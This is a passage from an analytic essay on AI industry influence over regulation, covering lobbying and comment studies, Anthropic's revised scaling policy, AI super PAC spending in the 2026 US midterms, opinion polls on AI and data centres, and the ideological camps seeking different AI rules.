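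| Media capture | Shaping press coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Political money, but also speaking invitations and prestige | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying or disrupting the work of a standards body | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

Companies often set the agenda by warning that regulation would make the United States lose an AI race with China. Some agenda-setting was subtler. The former staffer said companies like to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with an army that produces all the statistics. An AI ethics researcher complained that attention to generated text and images drew scrutiny away from AI's use in policing, surveillance and the military.

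Several experts described people moving between government and industry. Cédric O, a former French minister, joined the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. Companies can also help pay for technical staff in government offices. The former staffer thought their expertise sometimes makes a congressional office less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. This could be because the staff correct errors or because they protect their sponsors.

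Most of the experts feared weak regulation or none at all. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, requirements that fall on the businesses using a model rather than on its developer, and reliance on self-regulation alone. Some also worried that lawmakers would pursue one goal at the expense of others. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, although most public accusations of capture are about this.

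In early 2024, most of the experts did not think American policy on general-purpose AI had been captured yet. None of the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union had enforced rules specific to general-purpose AI by then, so there was little to capture.

The counts have other limits. Wei and colleagues found some of the experts through people they knew, and excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Showing the experts a list probably prompted some of their answers. Agenda-setting came up as important in 15 interviews, but that doesn't show that it changes laws more than donations do. The interviews are most useful for their examples, which show how a channel can work and where an investigator might look for documents.

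### Lobbying disclosures and public comments

American lobbyists must report who pays them, roughly how much, and which bills or subjects they raise. Wei and colleagues cite the consumer group Public Citizen, which found that the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 per cent between 2022 and 2023. Industry had hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. In Europe, a think-tank executive told the interviewers that 77 per cent of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission members registered that year were with industry.

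The number of companies lobbying on AI more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, according to an Associated Press report cited in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025). OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Meta reported more than $24 million in 2024, but that total also covers subjects such as privacy and children's safety.

These figures are better evidence of access than of success. Businesses employ most of the lobbyists on most subjects, so the 85 per cent share may not be specific to AI. The reports also don't show whether a lobbyist wanted to strengthen a bill or weaken it. Two companies could file nearly identical forms after spending a year lobbying on opposite sides of a proposal for compulsory audits.

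Public comments show what a company asks for. Anyone can comment when a US federal agency proposes a rule or requests information, and the agency must consider the comments on a proposed rule before it decides. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, used these comments to test the theory of information capture, which holds that regulated companies gain control by supplying more technical material than anyone else can.

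The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests from ten agencies. Removing duplicates from mass campaigns, secondary attachments and comments shorter than two pages left 2,664. They used an AI model to extract every citation and compared the results with documents they had annotated by hand.

The researchers found that, at equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as those from individual businesses, although the theory would lead us to expect heavily footnoted comments from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mainly cited websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so firms may leave the legal argument to the associations that represent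 them.

Tran and colleagues also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. Just 38 of the 779 commenters, including universities and civil society groups as well as businesses, produced more than half of all self-citations. About 64 per cent of businesses' citations of their own research were to preprints, which had not yet passed peer review, compared with about 39 per cent for universities.

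The researchers conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. That is reasonable, but their method could miss the most important kind of knowledge. A developer's comment describing an unpublished test of its own model cites nothing, yet it may give an agency more information than a comment with 40 footnotes. Tran and colleagues did not record what each comment asked for or whether the agency agreed. They cite Alexander Love, who studied 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

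### What 100 news articles can prove

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest claims about capture. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news about AI regulation. Drawing on these discussions and earlier research, they listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories. Two team members then read each of 100 news articles and recorded which mechanisms appeared in it, finding 249 instances in total.

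The paper's totals add up. It lists 27 mechanisms, and the two sets of articles contain 79 and 170 instances. But the sets were selected very differently. The first contains 25 articles drawn at random from 100 that the researchers had deliberately collected because they were about regulation and capture. The second contains 75 Reuters articles from a systematic search around the AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. The summary on the researchers' website describes all 100 articles in the two sets as coming from around those events, which is true only of the second set.

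The choice of articles strongly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the researchers' own articles but only 3 per cent of the Reuters ones. The revolving door, in which people move between government and the companies it regulates, appeared in 24 and 5 per cent respectively. The Reuters figure surely understates how much lobbying takes place, since the disclosures show it going on all the time and routine meetings with legislators seldom make the news.

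The coding was also difficult. Before discussing their answers, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any labels they still could not agree on. This is a legitimate method, but a different pair of readers might well have reached a different total.

A more basic problem is that the list includes things that may not be capture. One is breaking existing copyright or privacy law, which harms people but does not change a rule. Another is a government "adopting industry framing". A minister who concluded, without any company's influence, that strict rules would slow growth could therefore count as an instance. The definition Wei and colleagues use would also require evidence of industry influence and of a policy that harmed the public.

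Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and that their results do not show whether the mechanisms affected any regulation. They still conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, which is a stronger claim than 100 articles can support. They also looked only for corporate tactics, so readers cannot compare the companies' influence with that of campaigners or security officials.

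The articles can show how people argue against regulation in public. Nearly half contained an argument that the researchers took to be justifying capture. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15). When governments repeated industry's arguments, they most often talked about competitiveness. This fits the agenda-setting that Wei's experts described, but it does not show who persuaded whom.

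### Safety research as an argument against law

Yew and Judge ask whether companies use safety work itself to avoid binding rules. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote that people can reduce the burden of a law either by arranging their conduct so that it does not apply or by getting it changed. Yew and Judge argue that technical methods can serve either purpose.

Synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real data, is an example of avoidance. A company that trains a model on it can argue that privacy law does not apply because the data describes no real person. The company may also be protecting people's privacy, and Yew and Judge do not dispute this, but they argue that regulators who look only at the protective purpose of such methods will miss the purpose of avoiding the law.

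Their main example of changing the law is the testing of models for dangerous capabilities. Companies say these tests are rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments to apply certain safeguards if a model gets a certain result. But when lawmakers propose binding rules, companies say the science is too young. In a 2023 submission to the US government, OpenAI called the science of evaluating AI risks "nascent" and urged officials to help it mature. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to California in 2024 that because the science was immature, the state should not legislate "too prescriptively, too early".

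The two positions are compatible because a test can be good enough for a company to use as a warning about its own model and still too unreliable for deciding whether the company has broken the law. An independent scientist might give the same advice as Amodei, who also saw benefits in pushing companies to invest in this research. Yew and Judge make a conceptual argument, without counts or a test of what companies intended, so they can show that safety work helps companies resist regulation but not that companies do it for that reason.

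Later events support part of the argument. Voluntary frameworks shaped what California, New York and Illinois required, though they did not prevent legislation. All three states made large developers publish such frameworks. The companies therefore had effective control over much of the rules' content before any legislator had formal control. One of Wei's experts meant this in saying that such announcements essentially set the agenda for regulation.

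### A promise to pause, and its removal

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one of the best-known sets of rules an AI company has written for itself. Published in 2023, it set out safety levels modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not provide them. The company also reassured customers that the policy would not alter current uses of its model Claude or interrupt their access to it.

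A rewritten policy without that promise took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published plans for improving safety and on reports about the risks of the company's models.

The new condition makes Anthropic's restraint depend on its rivals. Under the new policy, it would feel obliged to consider a pause only when it was far ahead, which is also when it would lose least by pausing. Anthropic and its competitors have the strongest reason to skimp on safety when they are close. A handful of companies can fail to act together if each loses by holding back alone, even though Olson thought that small groups find cooperation easier than large ones.

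In Anthropic's defence, it changed the policy openly, and some rivals never made such a promise. A pause by one developer might also do little for safety if a less careful one took the lead. But that was equally true when Anthropic made the promise in 2023, so people who relied on it had reason to feel misled.

Outsiders could do little about the change. Even California's law would not have prevented it, because the law lets developers rewrite their own safety frameworks. The removal may also affect future laws, because legislators have so far tended to require what the leading companies already do, and a promise the companies have dropped is harder to present as normal practice.

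### What different companies ask for

Lobbying counts group companies together as "the AI industry", but those companies can want opposite things. Their submissions help show these differences because each one commits a company to a position in writing. Several submissions in the table date from March 2025, when the White House asked for proposals for its AI Action Plan. Others come from consultations on particular laws.

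| Company | Main business | What it has asked for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Access to its own models | A voluntary federal partnership that shields developers from state rules, and freedom to train on copyrighted material |
| Anthropic | Access to its own models, mainly for businesses | Federal testing for national security risks, and tighter controls on chip exports |
| Google | Advertising, cloud computing and its own models | National rules in place of state ones, copyright exceptions, and export rules that burden cloud providers less |
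| Meta | Advertising, with some models free to download | Through an industry alliance, exceptions for open models in California's SB 1047 |
| Nvidia | Chips | Fewer limits on selling chips abroad |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Stakes in start-ups | Rules on harmful uses of AI rather than on developing models, and no patchwork of state laws |

Most of these requests would shift the burden of regulation to somebody else. Nvidia would prefer that governments regulate things other than chip sales. Anthropic sells no chips and competes with Chinese developers that need them, so it would lose little from tighter export controls. A venture capital firm gains when its start-ups can build models freely, and rules on harmful uses would apply to whoever misuses the product.

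Google's submissions on the EU's AI Act show how specific such requests can be. In 2021 it asked the EU to exempt open-source software from the law, arguing that this software was critical to innovation. It also warned that privacy-protecting techniques would make it hard for developers to meet the draft's data requirements or to give regulators direct access to the data. Yew and Judge point out that the final Act exempted many open-source systems, although other companies and researchers wanted this too.

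Companies then had a reason to influence the definition of "open." Meta described its Llama models as open source, but critics disputed this because Meta withheld information that open-source developers normally share. A company that persuades journalists and officials to use its definition may gain an exemption without lobbying for a new clause.

Business models do not fully explain companies' positions on regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic earn money in much the same way, yet OpenAI supported the Illinois bill to limit developers' liability and Anthropic opposed it. Either the two companies judged their commercial interests differently, or something else mattered, such as their stated missions, staff or reputations.

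A company can also take more than one position at a time. Wei and colleagues cite reports that many companies which support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A congressional staffer told them that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and other experts said that an association's largest members have more control over what it does. A developer could therefore endorse a bill while its membership fees help pay for a trade association's campaign against it.

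### Do developers who ask for rules want to shut out rivals?

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. According to ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

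Critics of such appeals suspect a commercial motive. A slowdown would tend to keep the leading companies ahead, and costly tests and licences would keep newcomers out, as Stigler predicted. One of Wei's experts described a milder version, in which a large company asks the government to require what it already does. The company avoids new expense, while its competitors have to match its practices.

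Wei and colleagues question whether some companies and investors that warn of regulatory capture are sincere, since the warnings help them resist regulation. Writers on the forum LessWrong call this tactic *reverse regulatory capture*. It works best on people who distrust big companies, because those people worry most that regulators will give in to the companies.

Some evidence goes against the charge. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that in recent decades technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, and have more often used existing rules to their advantage. The paper opposes a central AI regulator, so this point does not entirely support its case. An economist in Wei's interviews thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run cost billions of dollars, since few newcomers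 could afford one anyway.

That argument is weaker for companies just behind the leaders. They can pay for the training run, but a rule that delays them or restricts open models could still determine which of them catch up. Another expert doubted the charge because AI developers' products were not yet commercially successful. That reason no longer holds, because frontier developers now have large revenues.

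The developers' best reply is that they would bind themselves too. Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators whether or not anyone else did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. They can also argue that a company that slows down alone will fall behind its competitors, so even a sincere company has a reason to ask for binding rules. The laws that Anthropic has endorsed exempt small developers, which suggests that it isn't trying to keep out start-ups, though it could still want to restrain rivals of its own size.

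Four kinds of evidence would help to tell the two motives apart:

1. Private requests. Draft amendments, emails to legislators and instructions to trade associations would show whether a company tried to weaken a rule that it praised in public.
2. The distribution of costs. A company that accepts a limit on its own next model is more likely to want restraint than one that backs limits only on others.
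3. Consistency when its position changes. A freeze helps a leader and hurts a company that has fallen behind. Support that survives a loss of the lead is harder to explain as self-interest.
4. Costly action without a law. Embedded evaluators are good evidence if they can publish what they find or delay a release, and weak evidence if the company can silence or dismiss them.

Anthropic's record on these points is mixed. Its endorsement of California's SB 53 is weak evidence of sincerity, because the law mostly required what the company was already doing. Its opposition to the Illinois liability bill is stronger evidence, because the bill would have protected Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Dropping the promise to pause is consistent with a company that would hold back if others did, or with one that was never willing to accept the disadvantages of holding back.

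A company may have both motives, in which case researchers can't separate them by reading its essays and endorsements. The proposed FRONTIER Act would be a better test, because it would give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to stop a model's development, which threatens whichever company is furthest ahead. Researchers could learn more about Anthropic's and OpenAI's motives from records of what they ask Congress to do with that clause, directly and through their trade associations, than from their public support for a slower pace.

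## Election spending, votes and opinion surveys

AI executives and investors have tried to influence who gets elected. Two networks with opposing views on AI regulation each spent tens of millions of dollars on the US midterm elections of November 2026, mainly through super PACs. These are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates.

### Leading the Future and Public First

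The super PAC Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million.

The network copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on the 2024 congressional races and backed the winner in 52 of the 61 contests where they spent at least $100,000. They spent $40 million to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto sceptic who led the banking committee.

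Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future and support stricter rules. By September its nonprofit arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections, although Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. The ban may have had little effect, because Anthropic's money could pay for the nonprofit's other work and free other donors' money for campaigns.

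Each network has one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans, so each could hope for allies in Congress whichever party won.

### What the different totals count

Published totals for these networks differ by tens of millions of dollars, partly because some come from the groups themselves and others from official filings. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports what Leading the Future said it had raised. Citation Needed, a project by the writer Molly White, adds up what super PACs report to the Federal Election Commission.

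| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $140 million | Money that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised by April 2026 | Axios |
| $75.8 million | Donations to Leading the Future's three super PACs, in filings available in July | Citation Needed |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future's spending on the midterms | NDTV Profit |
| More than $63 million | Public First's spending on the midterms, by its own count | NDTV Profit |
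| $50.7 million | Both networks' spending on the primaries | Sledge |
| $79 million | All AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |

The difference between $140 million and $75.8 million probably includes pledges and gifts to Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, which does not have to name its donors. Some of the pledged money may never have arrived, since Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million. Adding up each committee's receipts can also count the same money twice. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the lead committee moved $20 million to its two affiliates in the second quarter.

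The two networks' own totals add up to at least $117 million, more than the $79 million that went to congressional races. Part of the gap is spending on state contests, such as the more than $2 million Leading the Future spent supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. Advertising about issues rather than candidates may explain some of the rest.

Even the official filings are incomplete. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, says the super PAC's network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

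### Two contests with opposite results

Leading the Future campaigned against only one candidate, Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Bores ran in the Democratic primary for a safely Democratic House seat in Manhattan. The network spent more than $8.1 million against him, partly on adverts about his former job at Palantir, a software company that works for the immigration authorities. In June he lost to Micah Lasher by about four points.

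The industry backed the winning side but was not the bigger spender. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that groups favouring AI safety spent more than $19 million supporting Bores. Former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg spent at least $10 million supporting Lasher, which made the two sides' spending nearly equal. Governor Kathy Hochul and the district's longtime representative also endorsed Lasher.

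When Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, traders on the prediction market Kalshi put Bores's chance of winning at 10 per cent. By the day before the vote, they put it at 31 per cent. The attacks may have helped him by making a state legislator nationally known, though the money spent on his behalf could also explain the rise. Lasher, who won, had also campaigned on AI safety, and he said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either AI company. Leading the Future therefore helped keep one author of an AI law out of Congress, but it did not clearly gain an ally there.

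NDTV Profit reports that Brockman cancelled his second gift to the super PAC after its victory in the Bores race, amid strong objections from OpenAI employees. In October the investor Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

*Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that two industry-funded super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million in South Carolina backing Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, but Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline."

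Graham's defeat does not show that the money was useless or that it hurt her. The linked committee Building the Future joined the race in its final weeks, when she already looked vulnerable. A group that tries to rescue struggling candidates will back many losers even if its adverts gain votes. The Nation's *8 Takeaways From Progressives’ Biggest Night in a Generation* recounts that Democrats also took Senate seats in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, so Graham would probably have been at risk even without any AI money. Sherrod Brown won the Ohio seat two years after crypto money helped to remove him from the Senate.

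### Why win rates prove little

NDTV Profit reported after the election that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, with two races still uncalled. Public First had backed 17 candidates, of whom 10 won. Leading the Future's higher win rate does not show that its spending was more effective, because it spent heavily on safe seats. A group that backed 40 certain winners and lost seven of eight close races would have the same record. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

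The national swing toward Democrats also distorted the results. Leading the Future backed the Republican Aaron Flint in Montana's 1st district. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* described the seat as reliably Republican. Flint won his primary but lost in November. The Republicans Public First backed also did worse than the Democrats it backed, which may reflect only the swing.

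Voters may not have known that AI was at stake. Leading the Future's adverts praised Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs. One advert's closest reference to AI was "promoting American technology investment", according to Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. In Oregon, an advert funded by the AI industry praised a Democrat for standing up to drug companies. Any votes the adverts won were not a judgement on AI policy.

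Money probably has more effect in primaries, where voters cannot choose by party and may not recognise the names. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) quotes Al Olszewski, who lost a Republican primary in Montana by 30 points after a super PAC spent $877,000 on adverts for his opponent. He said he could not compete with that kind of money, but such a wide margin may have had other causes too.

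Counting wins also misses deterrence, since Leading the Future could succeed without changing any result if legislators dropped their AI bills to avoid becoming its next target. Early in 2026 Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours tougher rules, said members of both parties were afraid of being targeted. After the election Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, predicted that members would fear voters more than AI money. Both men work for groups with a stake in the answer, and deterrence is hard to measure because a bill that nobody introduces leaves no public record.

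### What a better test would compare

What donors want is a change in what legislators do. Researchers could compare votes before and after the election by members whom a network supported with votes by similar members whom it did not. Let A be the share of supported members' votes that match the network's position, and B the same share for the comparison group. With 0 for before the spending and 1 for after, the estimated effect is

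D = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀).

If agreement rose from 50 to 65 per cent among supported members and from 45 to 55 per cent among the others, D would be 5 points, which is the supported members' 15-point rise minus the 10-point rise that occurred without the money.

To measure the networks' influence, researchers would have to compare the politicians they backed with others who had the same party, similar districts and committees, and similar earlier views. Otherwise researchers could credit the money for positions the politicians already held. Public First backed Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who both won House seats. They had already written state AI laws in California and Colorado, so their votes for regulation will not be evidence that the money persuaded them. The donors' effects are also hard to separate from those of other groups. The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending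 in Lockstep Against Progressives* describes Democratic primaries in which AI, crypto and pro-Israel money supported the same candidates.

Researchers have few votes to use as a baseline. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 is almost useless for this purpose, because nearly everyone voted the same way. A vote on preemption in the new Congress would divide members more. Researchers should also look at amendments and sponsorship, since a legislator can weaken a bill before anyone votes on it.

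The early signs are mixed. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support from the Leading the Future network, stressed innovation and competitiveness in federal legislation, which is close to the network's position. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, publicly supported state AI rules that the network's donors oppose.

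Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A network with a few dozen friendly members can therefore help block a federal safety law even after a bad election. But Leading the Future also wants Congress to override state laws, which needs the same 60 votes. A deadlock would leave those laws in place, which suits Public First better.

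### How much AI mattered to voters

In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that 23 per cent of voters in the same poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. According to other reports, that question also covered AI. Seventy-six per cent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

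Voters ranked data centres much lower in response to other questions. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important issue. Voters in exit polls ranked the economy first and the state of democracy second, according to The American Conservative's *Dems Score Stunning Midterm Wins*. Wisconsin voters in a Marquette poll ranked data centres below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

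These results are compatible because people can call several issues major when a pollster asks about each one separately, but have to choose when asked which is most important. The second kind of question is a better guide to what a legislator risks by ignoring AI, at least where voters care more about prices.

Opposition to data centres is also a poor measure of opinion about AGI. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, published in The Conversation, reports an August 2026 survey of a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, in which 65 per cent opposed data centres in their community. When asked why in their own words, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life, 10 per cent utility costs and 13 per cent a broad distrust of AI and its industry. A developer could meet most of those objections with quieter buildings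 and its own power supply, and still train a dangerous model there.

Opponents of data centres favoured Democratic House candidates over Republicans by 48 to 25 per cent. The link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But a single survey cannot show whether data centres changed people's votes or whether people who had already chosen a Democrat adopted the candidate's view.

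Large majorities also supported AI rules in surveys. In 2025 Gallup found that 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if this meant developing AI more slowly. *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (WSHU, 2026) reports a Quinnipiac University poll, taken before the midterms, in which nearly three-quarters of voters said they were more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails. Gallup's question included a trade-off, but Quinnipiac's covered AI alone, whereas voters in an election also consider a candidate's other positions and qualities.

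### Whom people trust to develop or regulate AI

People who want rules for AI may not trust a particular body to write them, and several surveys have asked about that trust. In *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked Americans how much confidence they had in various organisations to develop or manage AI "in the best interests of the public". Zhang, Markus Anderljung and colleagues asked similar questions of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Pew Research Center asked about governments and companies in surveys from 2025, and the New York Times and Siena asked about political parties in a September 2026 poll.

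| Survey | Who answered | What they rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 fieldwork | 2,000 American adults | Confidence in organisations to develop or manage AI | University researchers (50%) and the US military (49%) highest; most technology companies and intelligence agencies next; then governments and the United Nations; Facebook last |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 fieldwork | 524 machine-learning researchers | Trust in organisations to shape AI in the public interest | International and scientific bodies high; most Western technology companies in the middle; militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook low |
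| Pew, published April 2025 | 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts | Confidence in the US government to regulate AI, and in companies to develop and use it responsibly | Little or no confidence in government: 62% of the public, 53% of experts. In companies: 59% and 55% |
| Pew, published October 2025 | Adults in 25 countries | Trust in the EU, the US and China to regulate AI effectively | Median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% the US and 27% China |
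| New York Times and Siena, September 2026 | 1,503 likely US voters | Which party they trusted on data centres | Republicans 42%, Democrats 40% |

The public and the researchers disagreed most about the armed forces. About half of Americans had a fair amount or a great deal of confidence in the military to develop AI, while the researchers ranked militaries near the bottom. Neither result shows who would regulate AGI well. The public may have been expressing general respect for the armed forces rather than a view about AI. The researchers worked more closely with the technology, but many also worked across borders or for companies and universities that competed with military laboratories for staff.

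Researchers trusted international bodies, but the American public trusted the United Nations less than the military and most technology companies. A treaty body for AGI might therefore please the experts who designed it but struggle to win support in the Senate.

These surveys measure different things, so they cannot show a trend. Both older surveys predate ChatGPT, and trusting an army to build AI is different from trusting it to regulate companies. Pew's American results show low confidence in both government and companies, with experts only slightly less doubtful than the public. The 2026 result is the least informative about regulators. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* calls it a slight majority for the Republicans, but neither party reached 50% and the two-point gap is within the sampling error. Democrats won both chambers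 two months later.

### How public concern becomes control

Voters had the most direct control when a rule was on the ballot. They backed restrictions on data centres in 40 of 41 local measures in ten states, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. More than half of the measures were in Ohio, and some were only advisory. Limits on data centres can slow the training of frontier models, though a company may be able to build elsewhere.

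Public concern also changed what politicians promised. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had wanted his state to be the centre of AI development, but as opposition grew he announced that the state would stop issuing permits for new data centres. Public Citizen then found that it was still issuing some, and officials had to shut down an automatic approval system. Abbott still lost the election. His announcement satisfied part of the public demand before the permit office had changed its practice.

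Open support from the AI industry had become a liability for some candidates, even among voters who ranked AI below the economy, and the companies had to respond. By October, Leading the Future had moved most of its general-election money into safe seats. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan.

Voters have less influence over the details of a rule. A voter who tells Quinnipiac that he wants "stricter guardrails" might be satisfied with published safety frameworks, compulsory audits or Senator Sanders's ban on superintelligence. These would have very different effects on a frontier developer, and a legislator cannot tell from the poll which one to choose. That leaves the choice largely to the legislators, officials and lobbyists who work on the text.

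## Ideological movements: manifestos, networks and a test on legislators

Ideological movements rarely have formal control over AI rules, but they offer proposals, and staff to explain them, to legislators who are unsure which rules to write. They can also embarrass politicians who ignore both.

### Four camps and the rules they want

Campaigners who put catastrophic risk first fear that AI systems far more capable than people could escape control and kill everyone, or leave humanity with no say over its future. They disagree about how much evidence of danger should be needed to stop development. *Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British think tank, would have developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model failed would pause work on it and tell the others, who would pause related work until they had safeguards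 in place. Supporters can cite a survey of 51 experts, 93 per cent of whom agreed that developers should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though the statement was easy to agree with because it left "sufficiently" undefined.

A licensing system would go further by requiring developers to get permission before starting a large training run. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American campaigning organisation, wants to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public wanted it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000 people signed FLI's open letter.

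Accelerationists want AI to develop as fast as possible. Their best-known text is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who later helped fund Leading the Future. He writes that any slowing of AI "will cost lives" and calls the resulting deaths a form of murder. His list of enemies includes "tech ethics" and the precautionary principle, which holds that society should restrict a possibly dangerous technology before the danger is proven. He proposes no AI law, and very few would be consistent with his premises. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create. If that held for AI, a rule that blocked a useful system would mostly hurt the public. But the estimate is an average over past technologies, so it doesn't account for the possibility that AI could wipe out its users.

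Fortune (2023) asked about the lives that AI might end, which Andreessen leaves out of his sum. Suppose that AI could prevent D deaths a year, that a rule delays it by t years, and that the delay lowers the probability of a catastrophe that kills all N people alive by r. The delay then saves more lives than it costs, on average, if

r × N > D × t.

If 8 billion people are alive and a one-year delay causes 10 million preventable deaths (an invented figure), the delay is justified only if r exceeds 0.125 percentage points. Someone who thinks catastrophe has a 5 per cent chance, and that a year of safety work would remove a tenth of that risk, should accept the delay. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary, or that a delay would only give China the lead, should reject it. The two camps could therefore value lives in the same way and still want opposite rules.

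A third camp is most concerned about the harm AI companies already do and the power they are gathering. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other critics of large language models replied to an earlier FLI letter calling for a six-month pause. They wrote that the harms come from people and corporations, and dismissed powerful digital minds as imaginary. They wanted companies to disclose their training data, label synthetic media and take responsibility for the safety of their products. Rules on liability and individual rights follow from the same view and would apply to crude hiring tools as well as frontier models.

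Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, doubts that law will be enough, because governments rely on powerful companies to increase national strength and so have little reason to restrain them. She looks instead to the researchers and engineers inside these companies, who are scarce, well paid and hard to replace.

Populist, labour and religious critics object mainly to machines replacing people. They want protection for jobs, limits on chatbots that befriend children, and a local veto over data centres. Many of them signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which FLI announced in March in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). Supporters include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist.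 They want to prohibit superintelligence for now, deny AI systems legal personhood, and jail or fine executives whose products cause catastrophic harm. The organisers also published a poll of 1,004 likely voters in which 69 per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. Campaigners choose the questions in such polls, so the figure probably overstates public support.

### Cosmists and Terrans

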